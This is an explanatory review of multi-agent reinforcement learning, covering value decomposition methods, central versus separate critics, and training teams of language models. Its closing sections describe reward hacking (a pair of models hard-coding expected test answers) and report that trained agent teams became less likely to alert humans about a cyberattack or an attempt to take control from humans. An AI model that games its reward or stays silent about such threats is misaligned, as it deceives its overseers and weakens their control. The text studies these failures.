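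Checking the condition for all joint actions takes far too much computation, so QTRAN replaces it with penalties in the training loss, which are hard to minimise in practice. In the 2020 StarCraft comparison, QTRAN performed poorly in one easy scenario and took far longer than VDN and QMIX in another. Amato reports that QTRAN beats both on some tasks but that newer methods often beat it.

QTRAN also has trouble with the couriers. If the plan is "A to X, B to Y", the sum must be at least 16 for the opposite plan too, because that plan is also worth 16. This is possible only if each courier values both zones equally, and then neither can use its values to decide where to go.

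QPLEX splits each agent's value into Vᵢ, the value of its best action, and an advantage Aᵢ, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. In simplified form, it calculates

Q_tot = Σᵢ Vᵢ + Σᵢ λᵢ(s, a) Aᵢ

The weights λᵢ must be positive but can depend on the joint action a. If every agent takes its best action, all the advantages are 0. Any other choice lowers the total, so the agents' separate choices always match the best joint choice.

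In the courier example, suppose the Vᵢ sum to 16. For A, X has an advantage of 0 and Y has an advantage of −1. For B, these values are reversed. If both couriers are at X, only B's advantage is nonzero, and a weight of 6 on it gives the correct value of 10. If both are at Y, a weight of 10 on A's advantage gives 6. If A is at Y and B is at X, weights of 0.01 on both advantages give 15.98. QPLEX can therefore approximate the true table as closely as needed while still giving the two couriers different best choices.

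QPLEX may not learn every function it can represent. Its weights depend on every agent's action, so its network has more to learn than QMIX's mixer. Amato also points out that common implementations calculate these weights from the current state without the agents' histories. When agents have only partial views, such versions cannot represent every function that meets the matching condition. Even so, in 2024 he described QPLEX as one of the best-performing methods that train agents centrally and have them act separately.

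### Value splitting in 2025 and 2026

VDN and QMIX, the two oldest methods, remain the usual starting point, and *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) still calls them the two most typical ways to split a joint value. StarCraft battles remain a common test. Hu and colleagues (2025) and Kim and colleagues (2026), whose work on sharing parameters appears above, both used them.

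Some recent work applies the idea to new kinds of action. A StarCraft unit can compare its few dozen actions directly, but a robot's motor can produce any force within a range. Findik and Azadeh, in *Coordinated Q-Functionals*, presented at a conference in December 2025, have each agent's network produce the coefficients of a formula, such as

Q(s, a) = c₀ + c₁a₁ + c₂a₁² + c₃a₂ + c₄a₂² + c₅a₁a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the two parts of the action, for example horizontal and vertical movement. The network runs once for each state, and the agent can then cheaply evaluate many randomly sampled actions and take the best. A mixer such as VDN's or QMIX's combines the agents' values during training.

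Findik and Azadeh tested the method on six tasks in which agents covered landmarks, chased prey or controlled separate legs of a walking robot. It learned faster and ended with better results than methods that train a separate policy with a critic. The exception was FACMAC, which splits the critic's value among the agents in a similar way. The new method matched or beat FACMAC in five of the six tasks.

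Sums have also reached teams of language models through COSAC (2026), whose additive version has the same limitation as VDN.

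## Central critics compared with separate critics

VDN, QMIX and their successors split a team's value so that each agent can choose an action by comparing its own values. Actor-critic methods do not need the split, because each agent has an actor that chooses its actions. The critic is used only during training, to evaluate those choices, so it can estimate the joint value in any form.

During training, each actor chooses actions based on its own observations, and the algorithm records these actions and the team's rewards. It then uses these records to update the actors and the critic.

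A *separate critic* receives only one agent's observations, unlike a central critic, but in the experiments below it still predicts the team's return. Separate critics can use the same network. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, treats parameter sharing as an option within independent learning. The StarCraft experiments in this section all used parameter sharing, so their separate critics are a shared value function in the sense used so far.

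### COMA's advantage

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, one of the first deep-learning methods with a central critic. COMA is meant to fix a weakness of the simplest approach, which gives every actor the same TD error. If the team does better than expected, that error makes every agent's action more likely, including actions that hurt the result.

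COMA instead calculates a different advantage for each agent i:

Aᵢ = Q(s, h, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | hᵢ) Q(s, h, (b, a₋ᵢ))

Here s is the state, h contains all the agents' histories, a is the joint action and a₋ᵢ is the teammates' part of it. The sum is the average value of the actions b that agent i could have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each, with the teammates' actions held fixed. The advantage is close to a marginal contribution, but COMA compares the agent's action with its usual behaviour instead of removing the agent. This requires neither a simulator nor a default action.

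Suppose each courier goes to each zone half of the time, and the critic has learned the four payoffs. If B is at X, A's options are worth 10 and 16, an average of 13. If B is at Y, they are worth 16 and 6, an average of 11. A's advantages are:

| | B goes to X | B goes to Y |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to X | 10 − 13 = −3 | 16 − 11 = 5 |
| A goes to Y | 16 − 13 = 3 | 6 − 11 = −5 |

In every cell, the sign shows whether A's choice suited B's. But A has to choose without knowing where B will go, so A's actor learns from the averages, which are +1 for X and −1 for Y. Both couriers therefore start to favour X, just as they did when they learned individual values.

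They don't have to stay there, because the actors keep adjusting. Once B goes to X more than 62.5% of the time, going to Y gives A the higher average. If the couriers share one actor and it does not receive their numbers, both settle at 62.5% and the team averages 12.25, barely more than the 12 from choosing at random. With separate actors, any chance difference between the couriers grows until one goes to X and the other to Y.

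COMA's subtraction, like that of a difference reward, is meant to reduce noise and leaves the average update unchanged.

A network with one output for every joint action would be far too large. COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as input and has one output for each action of the agent it is evaluating. For the battle with 27 marines, the critic needs at most 36 outputs instead of about 10⁴².

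### COMA's early StarCraft results

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small StarCraft battles two years before SMAC appeared. They limited each unit's view to the firing range of the ranged units, which made the battles much harder. In battles between teams of five marines, a hand-written rule of running forward and attacking one enemy at a time won 98% of the time with a full view, but only 66% with the limited one.

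The table gives each method's average win percentage over 35 training runs. The separate critics had two versions, one estimating V and the other Q, and the table shows the better of the two.

| Battle between equal teams | Hand-written rule | Separate critics | Central critic, same TD error for all | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 67 | 81 |
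| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 65 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 36 | 47 |

The central critic added 4 to 27 percentage points, and COMA's advantage added another 4 to 17. But in the mixed battle, even COMA usually lost to the game's built-in program and did worse than the simple rule.

These results helped make central critics the standard choice. The evidence against them came from a different training algorithm.

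### Independent PPO and MAPPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an actor-critic method that limits how much a policy changes in one round of training. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A is the action's advantage, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage. With ε = 0.2, the actor gains nothing by raising the probability above 0.6. For a team, this also means that each agent's partners change more slowly.

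In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested independent PPO, which gives each unit a critic that uses only the unit's own recent observations. They compared its results with published results for MAPPO, which combines PPO with a central critic. Independent PPO won far more often on several hard maps.

A few months later, Yu, Velu and colleagues tuned both methods and found almost no difference between them on the same maps (*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, 2021). The table shows the median percentage of battles won in each study.

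| Map | Separate, 2020 | Central, 2020 | Separate, 2021 | Central, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Zealots in a corridor against 24 Zerglings | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 |

On the corridor map, one version of MAPPO lost every battle and another won every battle. Because versions of the same method can differ this much, a single comparison is weak evidence about central critics in general.

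Across the 23 maps in the later study, the reported median win rates average 95.2% for independent PPO and 97.1% for MAPPO with a carefully chosen critic input. MAPPO averages 95.1% with a simpler input that repeats some information. QMIX, which Yu and colleagues tuned with an equally large search, averages 86.8%. The gap between the two kinds of critic is largest in the battle of 27 marines against 30, where MAPPO won 94% with the carefully chosen input and independent PPO won 70%.

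Yu and colleagues found that several settings had a large effect on MAPPO:

- **Critic input.** Joining all the units' observations into one long list worked badly, especially in large teams. The game's general state alone was too little on hard maps, since it leaves out details such as which actions a unit can take. Combining the general state with the unit's own observation worked best.
- **Reuse of data.** PPO can train several times on the same battles. Fifteen passes led to poor policies on the hard maps, while five or ten worked well. Splitting the data into four batches per pass made MAPPO fail on every map in that test.
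- **Scale of the returns.** Rescaling the critic's targets to a standard range never hurt and often improved the result considerably.
- **Clipping.** Values of ε below 0.2 gave better final results, although very small values slowed learning.

PPO's clipping matters for separate critics too. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed it, independent PPO did poorly on all six maps they checked, and lowering the learning rate did not fix this. The separate critics in COMA's experiments were trained without clipping, so their low scores may partly reflect the training algorithm. Yu and colleagues cite a later benchmark in which QMIX clearly beat COMA in StarCraft.

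The central critic had a more convincing advantage in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. MAPPO's critic also received the player's own cards. Out of a possible 25 points, MAPPO averaged 23.9 and independent PPO 24.0 with two players, compared with 23.0 and 20.8 with five. The best five-player runs were much closer, at 23.2 and 22.5, so much of the benefit came from achieving good results more reliably.

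### Why both critics push the actors in the same direction

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2023) explains why central and separate critics often perform alike. The explanation assumes that each critic has learned the correct values for the agents' current policies, and that the central critic receives all agents' histories.

An actor's average update with a central critic is

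E[Q(h, a) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)]

The second factor depends only on agent i's own history and action. For each combination of these, the calculation can therefore average Q over everything the teammates might have seen and done before multiplying. But that average is exactly what a correct separate critic estimates:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ]

Substituting it gives E[Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)], which is the average update with a separate critic. A separate critic averages over the teammates while it learns its values, whereas with a central critic this averaging happens in the actor's update.

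The courier example shows the same thing. With a random partner, A's separate critic values X at 13 and Y at 11, an average of 12. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, the same as the averages of COMA's four numbers.

A central critic therefore does not solve the climbing game. It can learn that the best combination pays 11, but the players still choose their actions separately. The row player's update depends on the row averages of −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so the third row becomes more likely. Lyu and colleagues ran the game 50 times with each kind of critic, and both ended at the safe payoff of 5. A single controller that chose both actions reached the payoff of 11.

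### Why a central critic can add noise

Both kinds of critic give the same average update, but individual updates can differ. When A goes to X, a correct separate critic gives an advantage of +1 every time, while COMA gives −3 or +5, depending on where B went. A needs many rounds before COMA's values average out to +1.

Without a subtracted baseline, the additional variance of the central critic's update is

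E[Var(Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ) (∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ))²]

for each parameter of the actor. Neither factor can be negative, so a correct central critic never produces less noise than a correct separate one. COMA's baseline can remove some of the noise, but as the couriers show, it does not remove all of it.

Differences in what teammates observe also add noise. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, two agents each see a random binary signal and must guess the other's signal. The team receives 10 if both guess correctly, −10 if both are wrong, and 0 otherwise. No policy can do better than chance, and a separate critic correctly gives every guess a value of 0. A central critic receives both signals, so its values are 10, −10 or 0. These average 0 but have a variance of 50, and none of this variation helps the agents guess.

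The two kinds of critic performed identically in most of Lyu and colleagues' tasks. The central critic was less stable in a few navigation tasks where agents had to avoid collisions. In another task, two agents had to catch a moving target at the same time. The central critic did worse than the separate critics there when the researchers enlarged the grid from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12 cells, which increased the number of things the teammate might be observing.

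### Critics that receive only the true state

Many methods give the critic the true state instead of the agents' histories, because the state is shorter and contains no uncertainty. Lyu and colleagues show that this can introduce *bias*, an error that does not average out with more data.

One example is a game called Dec-Tiger. Two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The team loses 2 points for each round of listening, and each agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The game ends when an agent opens a door. The team gains 20 points if both open the safe door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors.

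Suppose the agents listen twice and then each opens the door that seems safer. The expected return at the start is −16.175, because the agents often open different doors. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are almost certain to open the right-hand door next, which yields 19.93 on average. After subtracting the penalty for another round of listening, the expected return is about 17.9.

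A critic that receives only the state has the tiger's position as input, but not what the agents have heard. Its estimate therefore combines moments when the agents have heard nothing with moments when they are nearly certain. Listening has a value of −18.175 whether the tiger is on the left or the right. The critic gives the actors no credit for what they have found out, although gathering information is the main difficulty of the game.

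Giving a critic the state can add noise even when it adds no bias. In another of Lyu and colleagues' examples, a barista serves tea without knowing whether the customer wants tea or coffee, which are equally likely. The reward is 1 if the customer wanted tea and −1 if the customer wanted coffee, so serving tea has an expected value of 0 given what the barista knows. If the critic's input also includes the customer's preference, its output is 1 or −1, a difference the barista cannot act on.

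Giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories removes the bias, so its values are correct on average, but in theory it also produces the noisiest updates of all. The original proof that COMA converges used a critic that depended on the state but not on the histories. Foerster and colleagues have since corrected this in an erratum that adds the histories to the formula.

When Lyu and colleagues trained agents on Dec-Tiger, agents with separate critics did better than agents with a central critic that received both histories. With the central critic, the agents stopped listening and immediately opened an agreed door, which gives an average reward of (20 − 50)/2 = −15 but avoids the penalty of −100. Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to noisy updates, which make it hard for either agent to rely on what the other will do.

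Bias in a critic can sometimes help. In a task where two agents could push a box to a near target worth 10 or a far one worth 100, agents trained with history-based critics, central or separate, chose the near target. Agents trained with a critic based only on the state sometimes chose the far one, apparently because the critic's errors moved them away from the safe solution.

### When a central critic is easier to learn

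All these comparisons assume correct critics, but in practice a critic is still learning while the actors change. A central critic often has the easier learning task.

In the couriers' game, the central critic has to learn four fixed numbers, which it can do from one visit to each combination. A's separate critic averages rewards of 10 and 16 for X, and that average changes whenever B's policy does. If B starts going to X 80% of the time instead of 50%, the correct value of X for A falls from 13 to 11.2, while the value of Y rises from 11 to 14. Until the separate critic has learned the new values, it keeps pushing A towards X. The central critic's four numbers are still correct, so its average update pushes A towards Y immediately.

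A central critic's advantage is smaller in longer tasks, because its values also depend on what the agents will do later. But it still has less to average over than separate critics do, and the state is usually simpler to learn from than a long history. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice as a trade-off, because separate critics give the least noisy updates once they are correct, but their values are the hardest to learn.

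For an unfamiliar task, Lyu and colleagues recommend a central critic that receives both the state and the histories. In their predator-prey experiment, this critic outperformed critics that received only one of the two. MAPPO's best inputs in StarCraft similarly combined the game's state with each unit's own observation. Lyu and colleagues recommend separate critics when no simulator is available or central training is impractical.

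Adding agents creates problems for both kinds of critic. A separate critic has to average over more changing partners, while a central critic has a larger input and produces noisier updates. Results for larger teams therefore vary. The central critic helped most with five Hanabi players and 27 marines, but Zhao and Li's attempt to train one for a whole ride-pooling fleet failed to converge.

### What the first StarCraft maps left out

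Researchers tested both kinds of critic mainly on StarCraft, whose first maps required less coordination than they appeared to. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that units in a battle rarely face a choice like the one in the climbing game, where both players must switch actions at the same time. A battle lasts many steps, so one unit can move first and the others can respond, which turns one hard joint decision into several easier ones. Independent PPO still failed in a simple game that did require simultaneous switching.

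The maps were also predictable, because each one always started with the same units in the same places. *SMACv2* tested how far a team could get by memorising a sequence of actions, by training policies that received only the unit's number and the current time step. On four of the maps, MAPPO did as well with these policies as with normal ones. With either MAPPO or QMIX, these two inputs were enough to learn a good policy on all but four of the maps.

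In Yu and colleagues' results, MAPPO with its better input and independent PPO were within four percentage points of each other on those four maps, where units do need to react to what they see. The largest gap between the critics was on a different map, the battle of 27 marines against 30. MAPPO's policies won many of those battles even without observing anything, so that gap is weak evidence that central critics help agents deal with limited views.

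Limited views mattered little on most of the early StarCraft maps, because the units could see far enough to share most of the important information. This also made state-only critics look better than they would in a game like Dec-Tiger. Lyu and colleagues combined COMA with different critics on several of these maps, and the state-only version usually did best. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such a critic is unbiased if the agents act only on their latest observation and the state fully determines what they observe. The early StarCraft maps come close to meeting these conditions, because a unit's observation follows directly from the state and enemies outside its view rarely affect what it should do.

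*SMACv2* draws the units and their starting positions at random for each battle, so a memorised sequence of actions no longer works. It also changes how far the different units can see and shoot. In an additional, harder version, only the first unit to spot an enemy is certain to see it, so teammates may have to work out from that unit's behaviour which enemy to attack. Several leading methods struggled on many of the new scenarios.

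### Comparisons in 2026

Newer results do not consistently favour one kind of critic. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) tested several methods in a simulated board game that combines cooperation and competition. MAPPO learned faster than independent learners and kept earning higher returns. The grid-world results of Atif and colleagues, described earlier, were less favourable to centralised learning, but their methods stored joint values in tables and had no actors.

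*EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), which studies the effect of carbon prices on Europe's power sector, describes independent PPO as simpler to implement and easier to tune than MAPPO. Independent PPO gives each agent its own critic, so adding an agent adds one more network of the same size, whereas MAPPO's central critic needs a larger input. According to the study, independent PPO is not guaranteed to avoid credit assignment problems. A central critic that gives every actor the same TD error has the same weakness, which is why COMA computes a separate advantage for each agent.

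## Teams of language models trained with one critic

The StarCraft units in the previous section chose from a few dozen actions, but a language model's action can be a paragraph of text or a piece of code. In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models with a central critic, a method they call CoLLM-CC. The main alternative has no critic and scores each of the team's attempts at a task against its other attempts at the same task.

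### A whole message as one action

Liu and colleagues treat the team as a Dec-POMDP. Each agent is a language model. Its action is a complete reply, and its history contains the prompts it has received and its own replies. A program combines the agents' replies and gives the team one reward for the result. In the coding task, one model writes a helper function while the other writes the main function, and neither sees what the other is writing. The reward depends partly on how many tests the combined program passes.

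A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a reply of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. Training raises or lowers the probability of the whole reply.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10¹²⁸⁰ possible replies of 256 tokens. VDN and QMIX require each agent to compare the values of its actions, which is impossible with this many replies. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) describes value-based methods as typically ineffective for language models for this reason. COMA would have to estimate its average over an agent's possible actions from samples. CoLLM-CC avoids the problem because its critic estimates only V, the value of the situation before the agents reply.

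### One training step with a central critic

Suppose two models have two turns to write a program. Training on the first turn works as follows:

1. Each model receives its own prompt and writes its function. The algorithm records the probability of each reply.
2. The environment combines the functions, runs the tests and gives the team a reward of 2. It adds the test results to both models' next prompts.
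3. The critic receives both histories. It valued the situation before the first turn at 3 and values the new one at 2.5. Without discounting, the TD error is 2 + 2.5 − 3 = 1.5.
4. The algorithm makes both models' first replies more likely, in proportion to the TD error. It also moves the critic's first estimate from 3 towards 4.5.

The second turn is the last, so the TD error includes no later value. If the revised program receives a reward of 2, the TD error is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and both second replies become less likely.

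The critic is a language model about as large as one of the agents, with an output layer that produces a number instead of text. Both agents receive the same TD error, the weakness that COMA was meant to fix. If the helper function was good and the main function contained the mistake, the error of −0.5 still makes the agents less likely to write either function again.

### Scoring attempts against the group average

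In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liang and colleagues proposed MAGRPO, a method that does not use a critic. It adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training single language models, to teams.

Suppose a team attempts the same problem four times, and its programs pass 2, 4, 4 and 10 of the 10 tests. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 3.

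| Tests passed | Score minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.67 |

GRPO uses the last column as the advantage, while MAGRPO only subtracts the average. The average replaces the critic's estimate. Training makes everything the agents wrote in the fourth attempt more likely and everything they wrote in the other three less likely. If all four attempts had scored the same, the advantages would be zero and the team would learn nothing from them.

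Over several turns, the attempts drift apart. By the second turn, each has different code and different test results, so the models no longer face the same prompts. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that ordinary group comparison does not account for this. MAGRPO deals with it by branching. From every situation it reaches, it samples K new joint replies, then K more from each of the results. With n agents and H turns, this requires

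nK(K^H − 1) / (K − 1)

replies. For two agents and K = 4, that is 40 replies over two turns and 680 over four.

Training can instead compare complete episodes that start from the same task, which takes less compute. With two agents, four episodes of four turns need only 32 replies. But a good second turn then counts as bad if the episode later goes wrong.

The group average can also be a poor baseline when some agents take part in only some attempts. Suppose a checking agent joined the attempt that scored 2 and one of those that scored 4. Both scores are below the team's average, so training discourages what the checker did in both attempts, even the better one. The checker's own average is 3, which would give it advantages of −1 and +1. *Dr. MAS* (2026) makes this kind of correction by using each agent's own reward statistics. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that a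 common baseline can make training unstable when agents' reward distributions differ.

### How CoLLM-CC compares

Liu and colleagues compared CoLLM-CC with MAGRPO and with CoLLM-DC, which gives each agent a separate critic. All the teams had two agents, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters each:

- **Writing.** One model writes a short summary of a Reddit post and the other a detailed one. In a second task, they turn the abstract of a scientific paper into two parts of an introduction.
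- **Coding.** The models write a helper function and a main function, then revise them after seeing test results.
- **Building.** The models place blocks in the game Minecraft to spell out a string of letters, or build a house while spiders attack. The score is the number of correctly placed blocks divided by the number of blocks in the plan, the building or both.

The table shows average scores in per cent over five runs. It includes a larger single model trained with a critic.

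| Task | Turns | Larger single model | No critic | Separate critics | Central critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Introductions | 1 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Code | 2 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Letters | 4 | 49.8 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| House | 4 | 55.9 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

In the writing tasks, all the methods scored about the same. The pairs' main advantage there was speed, since they wrote in parallel and took about half as long as the larger model. In the other tasks the single model had only one turn and no feedback, so the comparison with it is uneven.

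The central critic had its clearest advantage in spelling out letters. In coding, its final score was about the same as MAGRPO's, but it stabilised after about 2,000 training steps, compared with 5,000 for MAGRPO. The separate critics did not stabilise in the coding and building tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the partner's changing behaviour and, in coding, to abrupt drops in reward when a single wrong token breaks a program.

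The test sets were very small. There were only 16 coding problems, so each one changes the score by about six percentage points, and each building task had only two test structures. MAGRPO was also at a disadvantage in the building tasks, where the computation needed for branching limited it to two samples per situation. The house scores are too close to support much of a conclusion.

Training mainly made the coding pair more reliable on its first try. With ten tries per problem, the pair trained with a central critic solved 86.5%, compared with 85.3% for an untrained pair whose members worked one after the other.

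### When a critic is worth its cost

On the coding task, training took 11.1 GPU hours with the central critic and 4.5 with MAGRPO, for a similar number of samples. Each sample took about 2.8 times as much GPU time with the central critic. If the training steps in the learning curves correspond to samples, the extra time roughly cancels out the benefit of needing 2.5 times fewer samples.

A critic should be more useful when episodes are long and the reward comes late. It can score each turn from a single attempt, while a group method must finish several attempts before comparing them. If a task has one turn and is easy to score, averaging four attempts works nearly as well as a critic. Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, but their longest tasks had only four turns. They also compared the critic with the branching method, which needs compute that grows much faster than for sampling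 complete episodes.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) show that a team can learn much longer tasks without a critic. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists, with the same parameters but different instructions. The agents share files and a message board. By the end of training, an episode could last more than five hours. The algorithm compares 16 attempts at a task and applies one advantage to every token from every agent.

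After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. On a test of olympiad-level proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% as an organisation and 23.8% alone. Organisations did not help on coding benchmarks. When a single agent could write as many tokens as a whole organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the organisation's advantage, but took about three times as long.

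Avalon-M1's episodes were long, but late rewards were less of a problem than one would expect because Zarov and colleagues favoured tasks that reward partial progress, such as the share of software tests passed so far. They also needed large batches to get a usable signal, and they doubt that the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents. It is unclear from their results whether the agents would have learned faster with a critic.

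### Making a large critic reliable

Critics for language models are often unstable. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for the causes in single models, mostly on mathematics problems. Several changes made their critics more reliable:

- **Limit the estimates to the possible range.** If the reward is between 0 and 1, no correct value can be outside that range. An unrestricted critic predicted such impossible values, and training became unstable.
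- **Train the critic on the final reward.** A TD target includes the critic's own later estimate. In one test, the critic matched such targets almost perfectly while the model's training remained unstable.
- **Do not rescale the advantages in each batch.** Rescaling can turn advantages of 0.01 and −0.01 into 1 and −1, so a model that has almost nothing left to learn keeps receiving large updates.

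With these and a few other changes, a critic that used one response per problem matched or beat a group method that used 16, when both used the same total number of responses. Qi and colleagues also gave the correct answer to the critic but not to the model. This sped up learning but increased overfitting on a small dataset.

Qi and colleagues did not test teams, so any lesson for teams is an inference. CoLLM-CC trains its critic on TD targets, which caused problems in their tests. An error in the critic's estimate can spread little over four turns, but it could do more damage over hundreds. Training the critic on the final reward would avoid this, though a team's final reward also varies with what the other agents do.

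### Helping agents keep track of the task

A critic that receives long conversations must identify which details matter. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) introduced BCMAAC, a method that adds a component to track these details.

In one task, an agent can read the contents of a simulated phone but not change them, while its partner can change them but not look anything up. To move a reminder, the first agent must find it and send the details to the second, which can act only on a later turn. Both agents need to remember what the second already knows.

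BCMAAC gives each agent a small network called a *belief encoder*, which turns a structured record of what the agent has seen and which messages it has received into a short numerical summary. This summary goes to both the agent's language model and the central critic. The critic bases its estimate on the two agents' summaries instead of the full conversations.

During training, the encoder also learns to predict facts about the task, such as which pillars can safely support a bridge, and what kind of action the partner will take. The environment supplies the correct answers after each episode. After training, the agents keep their encoders but no longer need the answers.

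Chen and colleagues tested BCMAAC on six tasks, each with two agents of 4 billion parameters and two to four turns. The table shows success rates or answer scores in per cent, averaged over five training runs. The two columns after the one for the plain central critic show results for BCMAAC with only one kind of prediction.

| Task | Single agent | Plain central critic | Partner prediction only | Task prediction only | Full BCMAAC |
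|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 70.1 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 30.1 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
| Searching in two languages | 51.9 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Combining text and tables | 19.7 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| Using a simulated phone | 55.8 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| Managing files | 66.9 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

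BCMAAC beat the plain central critic on every task, by an average of 13 points. Partner prediction alone added about 5 points and task prediction alone about 8, so the two seem to help in different ways. Partner prediction helped more than task prediction only in building the bridge, where the agents work towards each other from opposite sides.

The gains may not come from a better critic, because the agents also use the encoder's summaries. BCMAAC also learns from correct answers that the plain method never receives. The test sets had 3 to 30 examples, with the bridge task at the low end, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

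On two tasks, the team trained with the plain central critic did worse than a single agent. On the file management task, one agent could only read and the other could only make changes, so the pair spent turns passing on information that a single agent could use directly.

### Credit between roles

CoLLM-CC, BCMAAC and Avalon-M1 give every agent the same training signal. According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2.5 avoided the credit problem by training only the agent that delegates work and leaving its subagents unchanged.

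Li and colleagues used difference rewards for a thinker and a solver. Removing the solver leaves no answer to score, so the solver's reward combines the pair's result with the solver's result when it works alone.

Li and colleagues also tried letting the models rate themselves and each other. An automatic checker gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The ratings shift each agent's reward by less than 0.2, so a wrong answer gets a negative reward even if its ratings are good. Compared with a shared reward, this method raised one model's accuracy on a competition test from 82.5% to 85% but lowered another's from 42.5% to 35%.

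*From Reasoning to Agentic* describes a method in which a language model reads the whole conversation and judges what each agent contributed. The method needs no training, but the credit it assigns is only as good as the model's judgement.

### When the team reward is wrong

All these methods depend on a reward that measures what the designers want, and a formula can fall far short of that. Liu and colleagues' score for summaries is based on the relative length of the two summaries, the variety and overlap of their vocabulary, and their use of connecting words such as "however", but not on whether they describe the post accurately. A score of 95% is therefore little evidence of accuracy, since a pair could in principle receive it for fluent text about something else.

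Designers already try to block some exploits. Liu and colleagues' coding reward includes a bonus when the main function calls the helper and a deduction when it then ignores the result. *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large teams of agents, makes its training reward depend on success so that agents have less reason to sacrifice the task for efficiency. Zarov and colleagues found problems in nearly all the publicly available environments they used, including opportunities for *reward hacking*, or earning the reward without doing the intended task. The hacks they identified included leaked reference answers and lookup tables.

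A whole team can learn such an exploit from a shared reward. In the example with four scores, suppose the program that passed all ten tests did so because the helper contained the expected answers and the main function just returned them. Both models would receive the highest advantage, and training would make each more likely to repeat its part of the exploit.

A central critic would not prevent this, because it learns to predict the same faulty reward. Suppose it predicts a reward of 5 for the task and the exploit earns 10. The TD error is then +5 for both models. If the exploit becomes routine and the critic's estimate rises to 10, an honest program that earns 6 has a TD error of −4, so training would discourage it.

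Difference rewards would not help either if the exploit needs both models, because removing one would make the program fail, so each would get credit for the full score. When all agents share parameters, as in Avalon-M1, an exploit learned in one role could also carry over to others. These predictions follow from the training rules, but the experiments described here did not test them.

During Avalon-M1's training, the share of episodes in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. Reviewers could in principle catch exploits, but they received the same reward as the agents they reviewed, so training gave them no incentive to object to one that raised the score.

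Zarov and colleagues measured whether the agents would report serious problems to humans. Throughout training, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves. But in two scenarios, one involving a cyberattack and the other an attempt to take control from humans, they became less likely to alert anyone outside the organisation. In a third scenario, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. They have not tested this explanation, but they plan to try rewarding agents for reporting such problems.
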